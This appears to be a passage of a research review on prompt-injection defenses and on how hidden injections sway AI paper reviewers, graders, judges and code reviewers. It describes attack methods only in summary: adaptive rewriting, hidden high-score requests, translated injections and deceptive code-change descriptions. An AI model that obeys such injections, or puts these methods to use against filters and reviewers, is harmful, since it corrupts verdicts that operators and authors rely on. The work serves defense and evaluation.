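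*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt-based defenses on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a benchmark of about 31,000 fixed attacks. The average attack success rate was 27 percent with no defense, 27 percent with a reminder and 11 percent with a sandwich.

### Training the model

StruQ, a training method, starts from ordinary examples of tasks and plants an instruction in the data of half of them. The developer then trains the model to give the answer it would have given without the injection. If x′ is the input with the injection and y is that answer, training minimizes:

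loss = −log p(y | x′)

The loss is small when the model gives y a high probability despite the injection. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to the same input, making the answer that follows the operator more likely and the one that follows the injection less likely. A later method, SecOPD, has the model answer the attacked input and trains it toward the probabilities of a teacher model that sees the input without the injection.

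Other developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a reward for the result. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, give the usual reward for an agent as:

reward = T × (1 − I)

T is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and I is 1 if it carries out the injected task and 0 otherwise. The reward is zero both when the agent stops work because it sees something suspicious and when it obeys the attacker, so the agent can't tell from the reward which mistake it made.

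An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by source, from the operator's at the top to text from tools at the bottom, and the higher-ranked instruction takes precedence in any conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5-Mini this ranking, generating new attacks during training. Average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, and unsafe behavior fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent. The model also reached the top of an internal test of prompt injection against agents, but the attacks in that test were fixed and did not adapt to the model.

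### Learned defensive tokens

Training a model's weights changes the model for everyone who uses it. Chen and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and put five new tokens before the input. They train only the tokens' vectors, about 20,000 numbers in all, with StruQ's loss. An operator who doesn't need the protection can omit the tokens. In one model, the learned vectors were over 100 times as large as those of ordinary tokens, so an operator probably couldn't get the same effect by writing a better prompt.

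On the benchmark of 31,000 attacks, the defensive tokens reduced the average success rate across the four models to 0.24 percent, calculated from the published results. Chen and colleagues then ran a harder test on 208 other tasks. The attacker knew the model's weights and the defensive tokens and used them to optimize a string that would make the model output a chosen word.

| Defense | Fixed attacks | Optimized attacks |
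|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Reminder | 58.5% | 97.9% |
| Sandwich | 68.4% | 99.8% |
| Defensive tokens | 1.7% | 48.8% |
| SecAlign | 0.6% | 37.4% |
| StruQ, training all weights | 0% | 28.8% |

The averages combine very different results for different models. Optimized attacks succeeded 1 to 2 percent of the time against the two Llama models trained with SecAlign, but 65 percent of the time against Qwen2.5 and 82 percent against Falcon3. A company that trains its own reviewer with SecAlign therefore can't rely on a result for someone else's model.

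### Detectors

In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) tested a detector that uses three language models instead of a single model. One argues that a text is an injection, another argues that it is harmless, and the third decides.

With Gemma 3 12B, the debate caught 74 percent of about 5,000 attacks and passed 74 percent of 330 harmless prompts that contained suspicious words. A single copy of Gemma caught 96 percent of the attacks but passed only 58 percent of the harmless prompts. The debate thus raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. The drop in attacks caught was larger with Llama 3.3 8B, from 60 to 15 percent. Wu and Maslowski acknowledge that they tested only static attacks.

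Two other detectors rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the submitted text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs an agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action again, the data probably caused it, not the user's request. In He and colleagues' tests of one small model, MELON reduced the average success rate of five static attacks from 33.3 to 3.9 percent.

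### Why a static test overstates protection

A static test measures the share of listed attacks that succeed, but an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a defense stops 98 of 100 wordings of the same request. A static test with all 100 gives an attack success rate of 2 percent, but a contributor who can try them one after another will get through.

The list of attacks may also be too easy. Benchmarks often consist of attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers may train a defense on similar ones. Real attackers can write attacks that aren't on the list, and have a reason to once the listed ones stop working. The zero result in the Trajectory Labs evaluation has this weakness because the test was static.

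He et al. point out that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. It can mean that the attacker knows how the defense works, or that the attacker can revise the attack after seeing each result. A test may give the attacker one of these advantages without the other.

### Twelve published defenses

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations attacked 12 published defenses, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports rates above 90 percent against most of the 12.

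The attackers could use a lot of computing power, because the aim was to test whether each defense could fail, not how much effort that took. Against some defenses they used the model's weights or output probabilities, and against others only its visible output. When attacking detectors, they also saw the detector's flag and confidence score.

The team chose the kind of attack it thought most likely to work on each defense. All the automated attacks repeatedly proposed candidates, scored them, and revised the best ones. One used the model's gradients, another used reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model rewrite earlier attempts up to 800 times. The team also held a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes.

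The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. Meta-SecAlign, a version of SecAlign for agents, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on a static test, but the rewriting attack succeeded against it 96 percent of the time. Keeping MELON secret gave limited protection. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95 percent with it.

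The table compares static attacks with the rewriting attack on 80 agent scenarios. All static attacks on GPT-5 Mini failed, so that model has only one column.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Sandwich | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 81% |
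| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard was the most resistant of these defenses overall, with rates between 49 and 71 percent across four models. It also disrupted ordinary work. The Gemini agent completed 39 percent of its tasks with PIGuard and 74 percent without it.

GPT-5 Mini also did better than the other models, but much of its resistance came from the model itself rather than the defenses. It would have scored perfectly on a static test even with no defense, while the adaptive attack succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues believe that more attempts would defeat GPT-5 Mini with any of these defenses, but they did not test this.

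They also conclude that prompting defenses don't make a model more robust. This fits the Gemini results, but spotlighting reduced the rate for GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent. The difference may be partly due to chance, because the team ran the search only once per scenario and says results vary a lot between runs.

People did better than the automated search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, participants collectively succeeded on all of them, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. That compares a group with a single search, but the best participant who attempted all 29 also beat the search, succeeding on 75 percent.

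Since no test can prove a defense robust, Nasr and colleagues want developers to attack their own defenses as hard as they can and make it easy for others to try. They still recommend detectors as part of a larger defense, because detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most of the experiments involved agents, so the exact rates may not apply to a model that only returns a verdict.

### Retraining on successful attacks

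Nasr and colleagues also note that in image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks gave little lasting protection. Training helped when it included a search for new attacks. Language model developers now do something related by training an automated attacker, collecting all the injections that work, and retraining the model on them.

A larger collection of injections doesn't always produce a stronger defense. In November 2026, He and colleagues compared two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and collected 4,282.

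The team then retrained two models on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training like StruQ's. It tested each retrained model on 40 new tasks with three attacks not used in training. The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack in each case, including the results for PIPETTE, the team's own attack tool.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
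|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four set-ups, but this evidence is limited. The three gaps were eight, one and two tasks out of 40. Even the largest, 19 successes against 11, would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two sets of results were independent. For Llama, PISmith's collection was also only 7 percent larger than RL-Hammer's. Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning is therefore the only clear case of a much larger collection giving a much weaker defense. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had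 already worked on them, so the rates describe known weak spots.

Size alone can't explain the result, because PIPETTE's collections were the largest and gave the strongest defenses. He et al. think variety matters more. Once an attack tool finds a technique that works, it can keep earning reward by reusing that technique on task after task. Both older tools include a measure to encourage variety, but these measures depend on differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its own by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

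PIPETTE uses a language model to describe how each successful attack works, then reduces those descriptions to a list of basic techniques. A second model estimates how fully the known techniques explain a new attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack tool receives an extra reward:

extra reward = success × (1 − share explained)

A reworded attack scores almost 0, while a successful attack that uses a new technique scores close to 1. By this measure, the techniques RL-Hammer found on Qwen3-4B explained about 20 percent of a separate set of attacks, compared with 60 percent for PIPETTE. But nobody has checked the model's estimates against human judgments, and He and colleagues don't claim that low variety fully explains the weaker defenses.

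The full PIPETTE method also changes how the defender learns. The model practices checking whether the material contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's task. Because the developers know where the injection is during training, they can calculate how likely each token of the model's answer would be if the model were told to ignore the injection, and how likely if it were told to obey. The training rewards tokens that are more likely when the model is told to ignore the injection.

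Models trained this way resisted fixed attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time against three of the four models and 2.24 percent of the time against the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B. The team also tested three of the models against two adaptive attacks, which kept revising over around 250 attempts per task. These are the results of the stronger attack on the same 40 tasks.

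| Model | No added defense | Earlier trained defense | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | none tested | 10.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B was originally trained to follow an instruction hierarchy, but the attack still succeeded on 37 of the 40 tasks before PIPETTE hardening. PIPETTE improved resistance substantially, and the hardened models remained about as good at ordinary tasks.

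These results don't refute *The Attacker Moves Second*, because He and colleagues used a much weaker attacker. Their attacks were rewritten by a model with 4 billion parameters, whose instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 attempts. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 12.5 percent of the time in the study by He and colleagues and 96 percent in the one by Nasr and colleagues. The attacker may not account for the whole difference, because the studies used different versions of the model and different tasks. Nobody has tested PIPETTE against the stronger attacker.

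The study suggests that training on variants helps most when they represent different techniques, but no one has a complete list of techniques. A thousand translations or rewordings of one request might close only one gap. PIPETTE also searches for attacks only once, before the model has changed, so it can't find weaknesses that the hardening creates.

### Injections in eight languages

Translation is one of the easiest ways to produce variants. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested translation on models that judge whether a passage answers a search query. They inserted either an instruction or the query's words into passages in English, Arabic, Irish, Hebrew, Russian, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. They counted a false positive when the judge rated a passage more relevant than human assessors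 had.

| Judge | No injection | Instruction in English | Instruction in other languages | Query words, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22% | 69% | 18–38% | 25–31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 54% | 31–62% | 30–38% |

Instructions had the largest effect, but translating them usually made them less effective. For GPT-OSS-20B, instructions in Swahili and Irish did not raise the false-positive rate. Against Qwen3-32B, however, Russian was the most effective language, ahead of English. An operator who tested only in English would have missed this, but the results don't show that unusual languages generally defeat these judges.

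The team then tried PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove injections before the judge reads the passage. It removed instructions well in every language but usually left the query words, because a passage that answers a query may naturally contain them. A version modified to also detect inserted query words removed nearly all of them. The team responded with reworded queries and with irrelevant text that resembled a natural passage.

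Vo and colleagues conclude that attackers can easily get around the modified filter, but their numbers are less clear. With filtering, reworded queries gave GPT-OSS-20B a false-positive rate of 19 to 23 percent, about the same as with no injection. For Qwen3-32B, the rate was 27 to 32 percent, compared with 28 to 30 percent for the original query words after filtering. Irrelevant text was more effective against Qwen3-32B, with rates of up to 35 percent.

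The filter sometimes removed or altered legitimate text, which could also cause false positives. The study has no results for filtered passages without an injection, so we can't tell how many of the remaining errors came from the attack rather than the filter. The baseline is also inconsistent, at 22 and 26 percent in the main table but 19 and 23 percent in the text. The team calls the study preliminary, but it does show on a small scale the pattern of adaptive attacks, in which developers add a rule for one kind of text and the attacker tries another.

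### What hardening costs an attacker

Hardening can still help despite these results. Trained defenses have reduced success rates for some attackers who revise or optimize their attacks, as well as for fixed lists of attacks. Even a defense that eventually fails may stop people who copy an old attack or give up after a few tries. A company that faces 50 attacks a year would benefit if most of them came from such people.

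Nasr and colleagues come closest to measuring how much effort hardening adds for a determined attacker, by counting the attempts they needed for a first success. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 attempts with no defense and 46 with PIGuard. With GPT-5 Mini, it was 58 with no defense and 110 with MELON. These medians leave out scenarios in which all 800 attempts failed, so they understate the difficulty.

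If each attempt cost a hypothetical 10 cents, MELON would raise the cost of attacking GPT-5 Mini from $5.80 to $11. That would not deter someone who wanted to put a security hole in widely used software. Nasr and colleagues contrast this kind of expense with cryptography, where breaking a good system takes more computing power than anyone has. They don't consider a defense secure in that sense if someone can defeat it with a day's work on rented hardware.

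To better measure how much money and time hardening adds to an attack, researchers could give the same skilled attackers a hardened reviewer and an unhardened one, then record what they spend on each, including on attacks that never work. They should also vary the number of attempts allowed. If the success rate stayed at 10 percent as attempts rose from 250 to 25,000, the defense would be a real barrier, but if the rate kept rising, the defense would only delay attackers. The tests by He and colleagues stopped at about 250 attempts, so they can't show which is the case.

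Such a test should also measure whether a successful attack can be reused. An attacker who needs 110 attempts to find an injection and then uses it on 50 submissions averages about two attempts per submission. The test should also account for blocking, which would probably stop a contributor who sent all 110 attempts to the company's own reviewer, but not one who practiced on a private copy.

Help Net Security suggests that buyers ask vendors how many distinct techniques they tested, how the system held up against hundreds of attempts, and how often it still completed its task. For a reviewing model, the last question would be how many good submissions it still accepts.

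## How well reviewing models resist injection in tests

Most published tests of hardening involve agents, but some researchers have tested reviewing models. They add an injection to a paper, an essay, an answer or a code change, and compare the model's verdict with its verdict without the injection. The results range from complete control of the verdict to no measurable effect, sometimes for the same model.

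### Paper reviewers that accept nearly everything

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024. The models reviewed the papers without an injection, with a short injected request for high scores, and with a short injected request for low scores. The table gives the share of papers that received an accepting score.

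| Model | No injection | Request for high scores | Request for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% |
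| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Human referees gave these papers an accepting score 43 percent of the time. Without any injection, six of the ten models accepted at least 85 percent of the papers, although their instructions included ICLR's acceptance rate of under 25 percent.

This bias makes it hard to judge an injection by the acceptance rate. The request for low scores cut Mistral Medium's rate from 99 percent to zero, so the model did follow injections. The request for high scores raised its rate only to 100 percent, because it had almost no rejections left to reverse. Ministral 8B's rate, which started at 89 percent, fell only to 42 percent with the request for low scores and rose to 90 percent with the request for high scores.

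It is more informative to ask what share of the rejections an injection reverses. If a model accepts a share a of the papers without the injection and b with it, and no acceptance turns into a rejection, that share is:

(b − a) / (1 − a)

This measure is 100 percent for both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the acceptance rate rose by 46 points for one and 6 for the other. It is also 100 percent for Mistral Medium, but that figure is based on about ten papers. For Ministral, it is 9 percent.

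The bias also affects how much harm an injection can do. A journal that relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have accepted 94 percent of these papers even without injections, so the reviewer itself would be a bigger problem than the injections.

The three models at the bottom of the table probably look robust only because they followed instructions badly. Between 56 and 70 percent of their ratings were not among the six that ICLR's scale allows. Keuper suggests that being able to follow instructions precisely may make a model easier to manipulate.

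Keuper's main test gave the attacker an advantage, because the software put the injection directly in front of the paper's text. In practice, hidden text also has to survive the PDF's conversion to text. When Keuper tested this separately, ChatGPT and two tools that read the file's text layer kept white and tiny text, while Google's Gemini website and a tool that read an image of the page did not.

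### Hidden text with and without an effect

GPT-4o's reviews were about as generous as those of most of Keuper's models. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 26 papers that ICLR had rejected, and its ratings averaged 7.93 out of 10.

The team first tried a hidden prompt that authors had used in real preprints. Over five reviews of each of two papers, the average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The team's own attacks raised ratings much more. With four ways of asking for a review and ten repetitions of each, the stronger attack raised the average for all 26 papers by 1.86 points, out of a possible 2.07, to 9.79. An operator who had tested only the prompt from the preprints could have concluded that GPT-4o was safe.

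Collu and colleagues tested other models on only two papers. The more effective of two attacks raised the average score from 6.40 to 9.39 with OpenAI's o3, and from 7.23 to 8.19 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Claude Sonnet 4, they tried only an attack meant to stop the model from writing a review. It worked all 40 times, but that doesn't show whether an author could get a better verdict.

In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tried 15 kinds of hidden text on 13 models. They used 200 documents for the eight open models and 50 of those for the five commercial ones. Some documents were conference templates with no scientific content, which no competent reviewer would accept.

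The most effective attack raised the acceptance rate of Mistral Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters, by 86 percentage points. The rate for Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters, rose by up to 82 points. Most attacks barely affected Qwen3, which is slightly larger than Gemma 3, but the most effective one raised its rate by 37.5 points. None of the 15 attacks changed the acceptance rate of GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini. The largest increase was 2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 (one paper in 50) and 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about six papers).

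These are the best results out of 15, so an author who had to choose one attack in advance would usually do worse. Some attacks backfired, and one lowered the acceptance rate of the open model Falcon 3 by 33 points.

Sahoo and colleagues argue that smaller versions of a model are more efficient but, in exchange, less resistant to attack. Their evidence is that some attacks raised GPT-5 mini's scores by up to 1.84 points out of 35 but hardly changed GPT-5's. This is weak evidence, since the higher scores did not raise GPT-5 mini's acceptance rate.

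### One attack on twelve models

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (May 2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. They placed the same direct command at the start of every paper, disguised so that a person would see harmless text. For each model, they looked only at the papers it had rated below 8 out of 10 without the injection. These are the results for ten of the models on the roughly 300 NeurIPS papers.

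| Model and release date | Rated below 8 at first | Of these, rating rose | Of these, reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 28.0% | 96.4% | 94.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, April 2025 | 60.7% | 55.0% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, August 2025 | 79.3% | 20.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, March 2026 | 99.7% | 22.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 97.3% | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, June 2025 | 46.7% | 77.1% | 68.6% |
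| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | 44.3% | 74.2% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, May 2026 | 48.3% | 78.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | 99.7% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, December 2024 | 6.7% | 100.0% | not given |

Bias also makes these rates hard to compare, because each model's rate covers a different group of papers. Llama 3.3 rated only about 20 papers below 8, and the injection raised the rating of every one. Across all papers, the injection raised 7 percent of Llama's ratings, 13 percent of GPT-5.4's and 33 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's. Llama looks safer than GPT-5.4 by that measure only because it had already rated almost every paper 8 or higher.

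A strict reviewer has the opposite advantage in the last column. GPT-5.4 mini almost never gave an 8, so its ratings could rise without coming near the threshold.

Some ratings would have risen by chance even without the injection. Li, Xiong and colleagues compared one ordinary review with one attacked review of each paper, so they can't tell how much of GPT-5.4's 13 percent came from normal variation between reviews. They also report that GPT-5.4 made fewer critical remarks about roughly a third of the papers after the injection. That could also be chance, since a second ordinary review would sometimes contain fewer criticisms than the first.

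The same attack's success rate against the same model can vary widely between sets of papers. GPT-4o mini's ratings rose for 96 percent of the low-rated papers from NeurIPS 2022, 92 percent of those from ICLR 2023, and only 26 percent of those from ICLR 2025.

The results for GPT-5 mini also conflict with Keuper's, in which an injection made the model accept every paper. Keuper's injection contained praise for the paper and a request for high scores, but no instruction to disregard the model's other instructions. Keuper also placed it before the paper rather than inside it. Either difference could explain the conflict, so it would be a mistake to call GPT-5 mini resistant without specifying which injections it resisted.

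### Attacks that use the reviewer's feedback

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, let an attacking model read the review, revise the hidden text and try again, up to three times per paper. They used 100 ICLR 2025 papers, which human referees had rated 5.12 out of 10 on average.

| Model | No injection | Best of four fixed attacks | Revised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
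| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.84 | 8.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |

The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of revising, because Zhou and colleagues kept the highest rating from any round. If ratings vary randomly, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, even when the revisions have no effect. This can't explain the near-perfect scores, but it could explain part of the increase with GPT-5.

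GPT-5 resisted overt commands better than it resisted text that resembled ordinary reviewing guidance. The revised attacks began with overt commands, which may be why they did no better against GPT-5 than the best fixed attack.

But GPT-5 was less robust than it appears in the table. When the team used the most effective text from the whole search on all 100 papers, GPT-5's average rating rose to 7.96, about a point higher than the separate searches achieved. An author who reused that text would not need to search at all. The same text raised Gemini's average to 9.12 and DeepSeek's to 9.78. The best text from the search against DeepSeek raised GPT-5's rating only to 5.88.

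Zhou and colleagues also tested a defense with DeepSeek as the reviewer. They asked it to look for injections before scoring each paper, and it found 99 of 100. Its average rating fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 it gave clean papers, but individual ratings were still more than 1.5 points too high for 25 papers and more than 1.5 points too low for 17. Ratings were more accurate when a separate detector removed the injections before the reviewer saw the papers. The detector found 97 injections, and only three papers were rated more than 1.5 points too high and none more than 1.5 points too low.

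The team then had a model write new injections designed to escape detection. DeepSeek detected only 24 of 100, and 30 papers were rated more than 1.5 points too high. Disguising the injections did weaken the attack, since only 25 of the 76 undetected ones raised the rating that much. But the model wrote each injection only once, and an attacker who kept revising them might do better. The team did not report how the separate detector performed against this attack.

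### Graders that resist without mentioning it

Teachers and employers also use models to grade written work. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Wharton business school, describes about 40,000 trials of model graders on 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. Each attacked paper contained a demand for full marks, either one sentence or a long paragraph, at the beginning, middle or end. Every model graded every version ten times on a scale from 0 to 10.

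The injections raised grades by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale, across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Claude's grades hardly changed, and GPT-5.2's changes were too small to matter. But injections at the beginning or middle of the longer papers raised Gemini 3 Pro's grades by more than 10 percentage points in some conditions, while those at the end had no effect. The injections raised grades from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, by nearly 20 percentage points on average. The long-paragraph injection was up to six times as effective on it as the single-sentence one.

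The models almost never mentioned the injections. The three newer models did so in 1.4 percent of trials. Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted best, did so in 0.1 percent, and GPT-4o mini never did.

An operator therefore can't use a model's reports to find out how often people attack it. Suppose the software company's reviewer faces 50 injections a year and has a 1.4 percent chance of mentioning each one. The chance that it mentions none of them is 0.986^50, or 49 percent, so the company could go a year without a warning and wrongly conclude that nobody had tried.

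If the model gives a correct verdict without mentioning the injection, the company also can't tell why the verdict was correct. The model may have recognized the injection and rejected it, or the injection may have influenced it too little to change the grade. In the second case, a slightly stronger injection might succeed, and the company would have no warning from the model's reports. The company would also miss the chance to block a contributor whose attempt failed.

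But the models may have failed to report the injections mainly because they weren't told to. When Zhou and colleagues told DeepSeek to look for simple injections, it found 99 of 100, though they tested a different model on a different kind of paper. Wanjura and colleagues suggest having another model check the transcripts. This would help only if the second model is also given the submission, since the grader's report alone rarely contains any sign of the attack.

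### Judges of model answers

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives attack success rates of 25.3 to 45.7 percent for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as judges, from 200 trials per model across four tasks. These were the more robust models in the comparison, but both are now several generations old.

Committees of judges did better as they grew. Attacks succeeded 39.4 percent of the time against three models, 26.8 percent against five and 19.3 percent against seven. The number of judges probably can't explain all of this. If each judge gives in to a share p of attacks, independently of the others, a majority of three gives in to a share:

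3p² − 2p³

With p at 43 percent, this comes to about 40 percent, close to the measured rate for three models. With seven such judges, 35 percent of attacks would still succeed against a majority, much more than 19.3 percent. The larger committees may therefore have included judges that were harder to manipulate, or the committees may not have decided by simple majority. A developer who added four copies of an already weak judge would probably not see the same improvement.

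Objections can also make a reviewing model change its verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a text is toxic or AI-written. The models reversed 25 to 71 percent of their verdicts in response to fixed objections, and 62 to 91 percent when another model argued with them. The reversals nearly always made the verdicts less accurate overall.

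This is pushback rather than prompt injection, but it matters for any reviewer that accepts replies. An author can answer a referee's report, and a contributor can dispute a rejected code change. A test with a single submission doesn't measure whether such replies change the reviewer's verdict.

### Code reviewers

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested how a reviewing model handles code changes that reopen security holes and come with misleading descriptions. Each change reversed a past fix for a real, publicly known hole. Language models wrote the descriptions in 15 styles. The reviewing model could read files, search the code and check the project's history before deciding. Its instructions did not mention security.

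Most of the descriptions make false claims about the change and contain no instructions to the reviewer.

Melo and colleagues first gave all 2,250 changes in the full collection to two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, and kept the 1,062 that at least one model approved. The published rates therefore apply to the harder 47 percent. A model that refused 80 percent of these and all the easier changes would have refused about 91 percent of the full collection. The selection is also unfair to the two small models, because it keeps the changes they had failed on.

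Eight models then reviewed the harder changes. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 (an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI) refused about 70 percent or more of them with every style of description. They therefore wrongly approved at most about 30 percent for any style, and possibly fewer, because some reviews ended without a decision.

The other five were the two small models plus DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Grok Code Fast. These weaker models refused fewer than 40 percent of the changes with the most effective descriptions and about half with the least effective. They differed widely, though. One style of description cut Grok Code Fast's refusal rate to 10 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused 80 percent.

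Descriptions generally worked best when they made claims that the model could not check against the code. Of the changes that GLM-5 approved with the style that worked best on it, it rejected over 80 percent when they came with other descriptions. Part of this difference could be chance, because each model reviewed each version only once and GLM-5 rejected most changes anyway.

Here too, resisting an injection and reporting it were separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 caught similar shares of the harmful changes, but Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the deception in about a quarter of its reviews and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1 percent. Models also often rejected a change without calling it a security problem. For one kind of memory error, Claude Opus 4.7 cited security in 30 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 20 percent. The models often described the programming mistake correctly even when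 they didn't mention security, so the omission matters less for the verdict than for an operator who wants to know about attacks.

All the changes in the test were harmful, so the results don't show how many clean changes each model would reject. Melo and colleagues also point out that the models may have seen some of the original security fixes in training. The models might therefore do worse on unpublished security holes.

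### Whether newer models resist better

The table gathers the main results. A model counts as superseded if its developer has since released a newer version.

| Material and study | Model | Without attack | With attack | Superseded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, Keuper | GPT-5 mini | 54% accepted | 100% accepted | Yes |
| Papers, Collu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Average rating 7.93 | 9.79 | Yes |
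| Papers, Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Average rating 7.06 | 10.00 | Yes |
| Papers, Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5 | Average rating 5.73 | 7.96 | Yes |
| Papers, Sahoo and colleagues | Mistral Small 22B | Change only | Acceptance up 86 points | Yes |
| Papers, Sahoo and colleagues | GPT-5 | Change only | Acceptance unchanged | Yes |
| Papers, Li, Xiong and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | All rated below 8 | 65% reach 8 | Yes |
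| Papers, Li, Xiong and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | All rated below 8 | 0.3% reach 8 | Yes |
| Graded work, Wanjura and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Change only | Almost no change | Yes |
| Graded work, Wanjura and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | Change only | Over 10 points higher in some placements | Yes |
| Graded work, Wanjura and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Change only | Nearly 20 points higher | Yes |
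| Model answers, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | Not applicable | 25–46% of attacks succeed | Yes |
| Code, Melo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, GLM-5 | No clean changes | At most about 30% approved with any style | Yes |
| Code, Melo and colleagues | Five weaker models | No clean changes | Under 40% refused with the most effective styles | Most |

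The rows use different measures and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the models. The best evidence of a trend comes from Li, Xiong and colleagues, who used one attack on several generations of models. Among OpenAI's small models, GPT-4o mini gave higher ratings to 96 percent of low-rated NeurIPS papers under this attack, compared with 20 percent for GPT-5 mini and 22 percent for GPT-5.4 mini.

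Google's models showed no such improvement. The share was 77 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in June 2025, and 79 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the newest model in that test and one of the easiest to manipulate. Newer models from some developers resist familiar attacks better, but a newer model is not necessarily more resistant.

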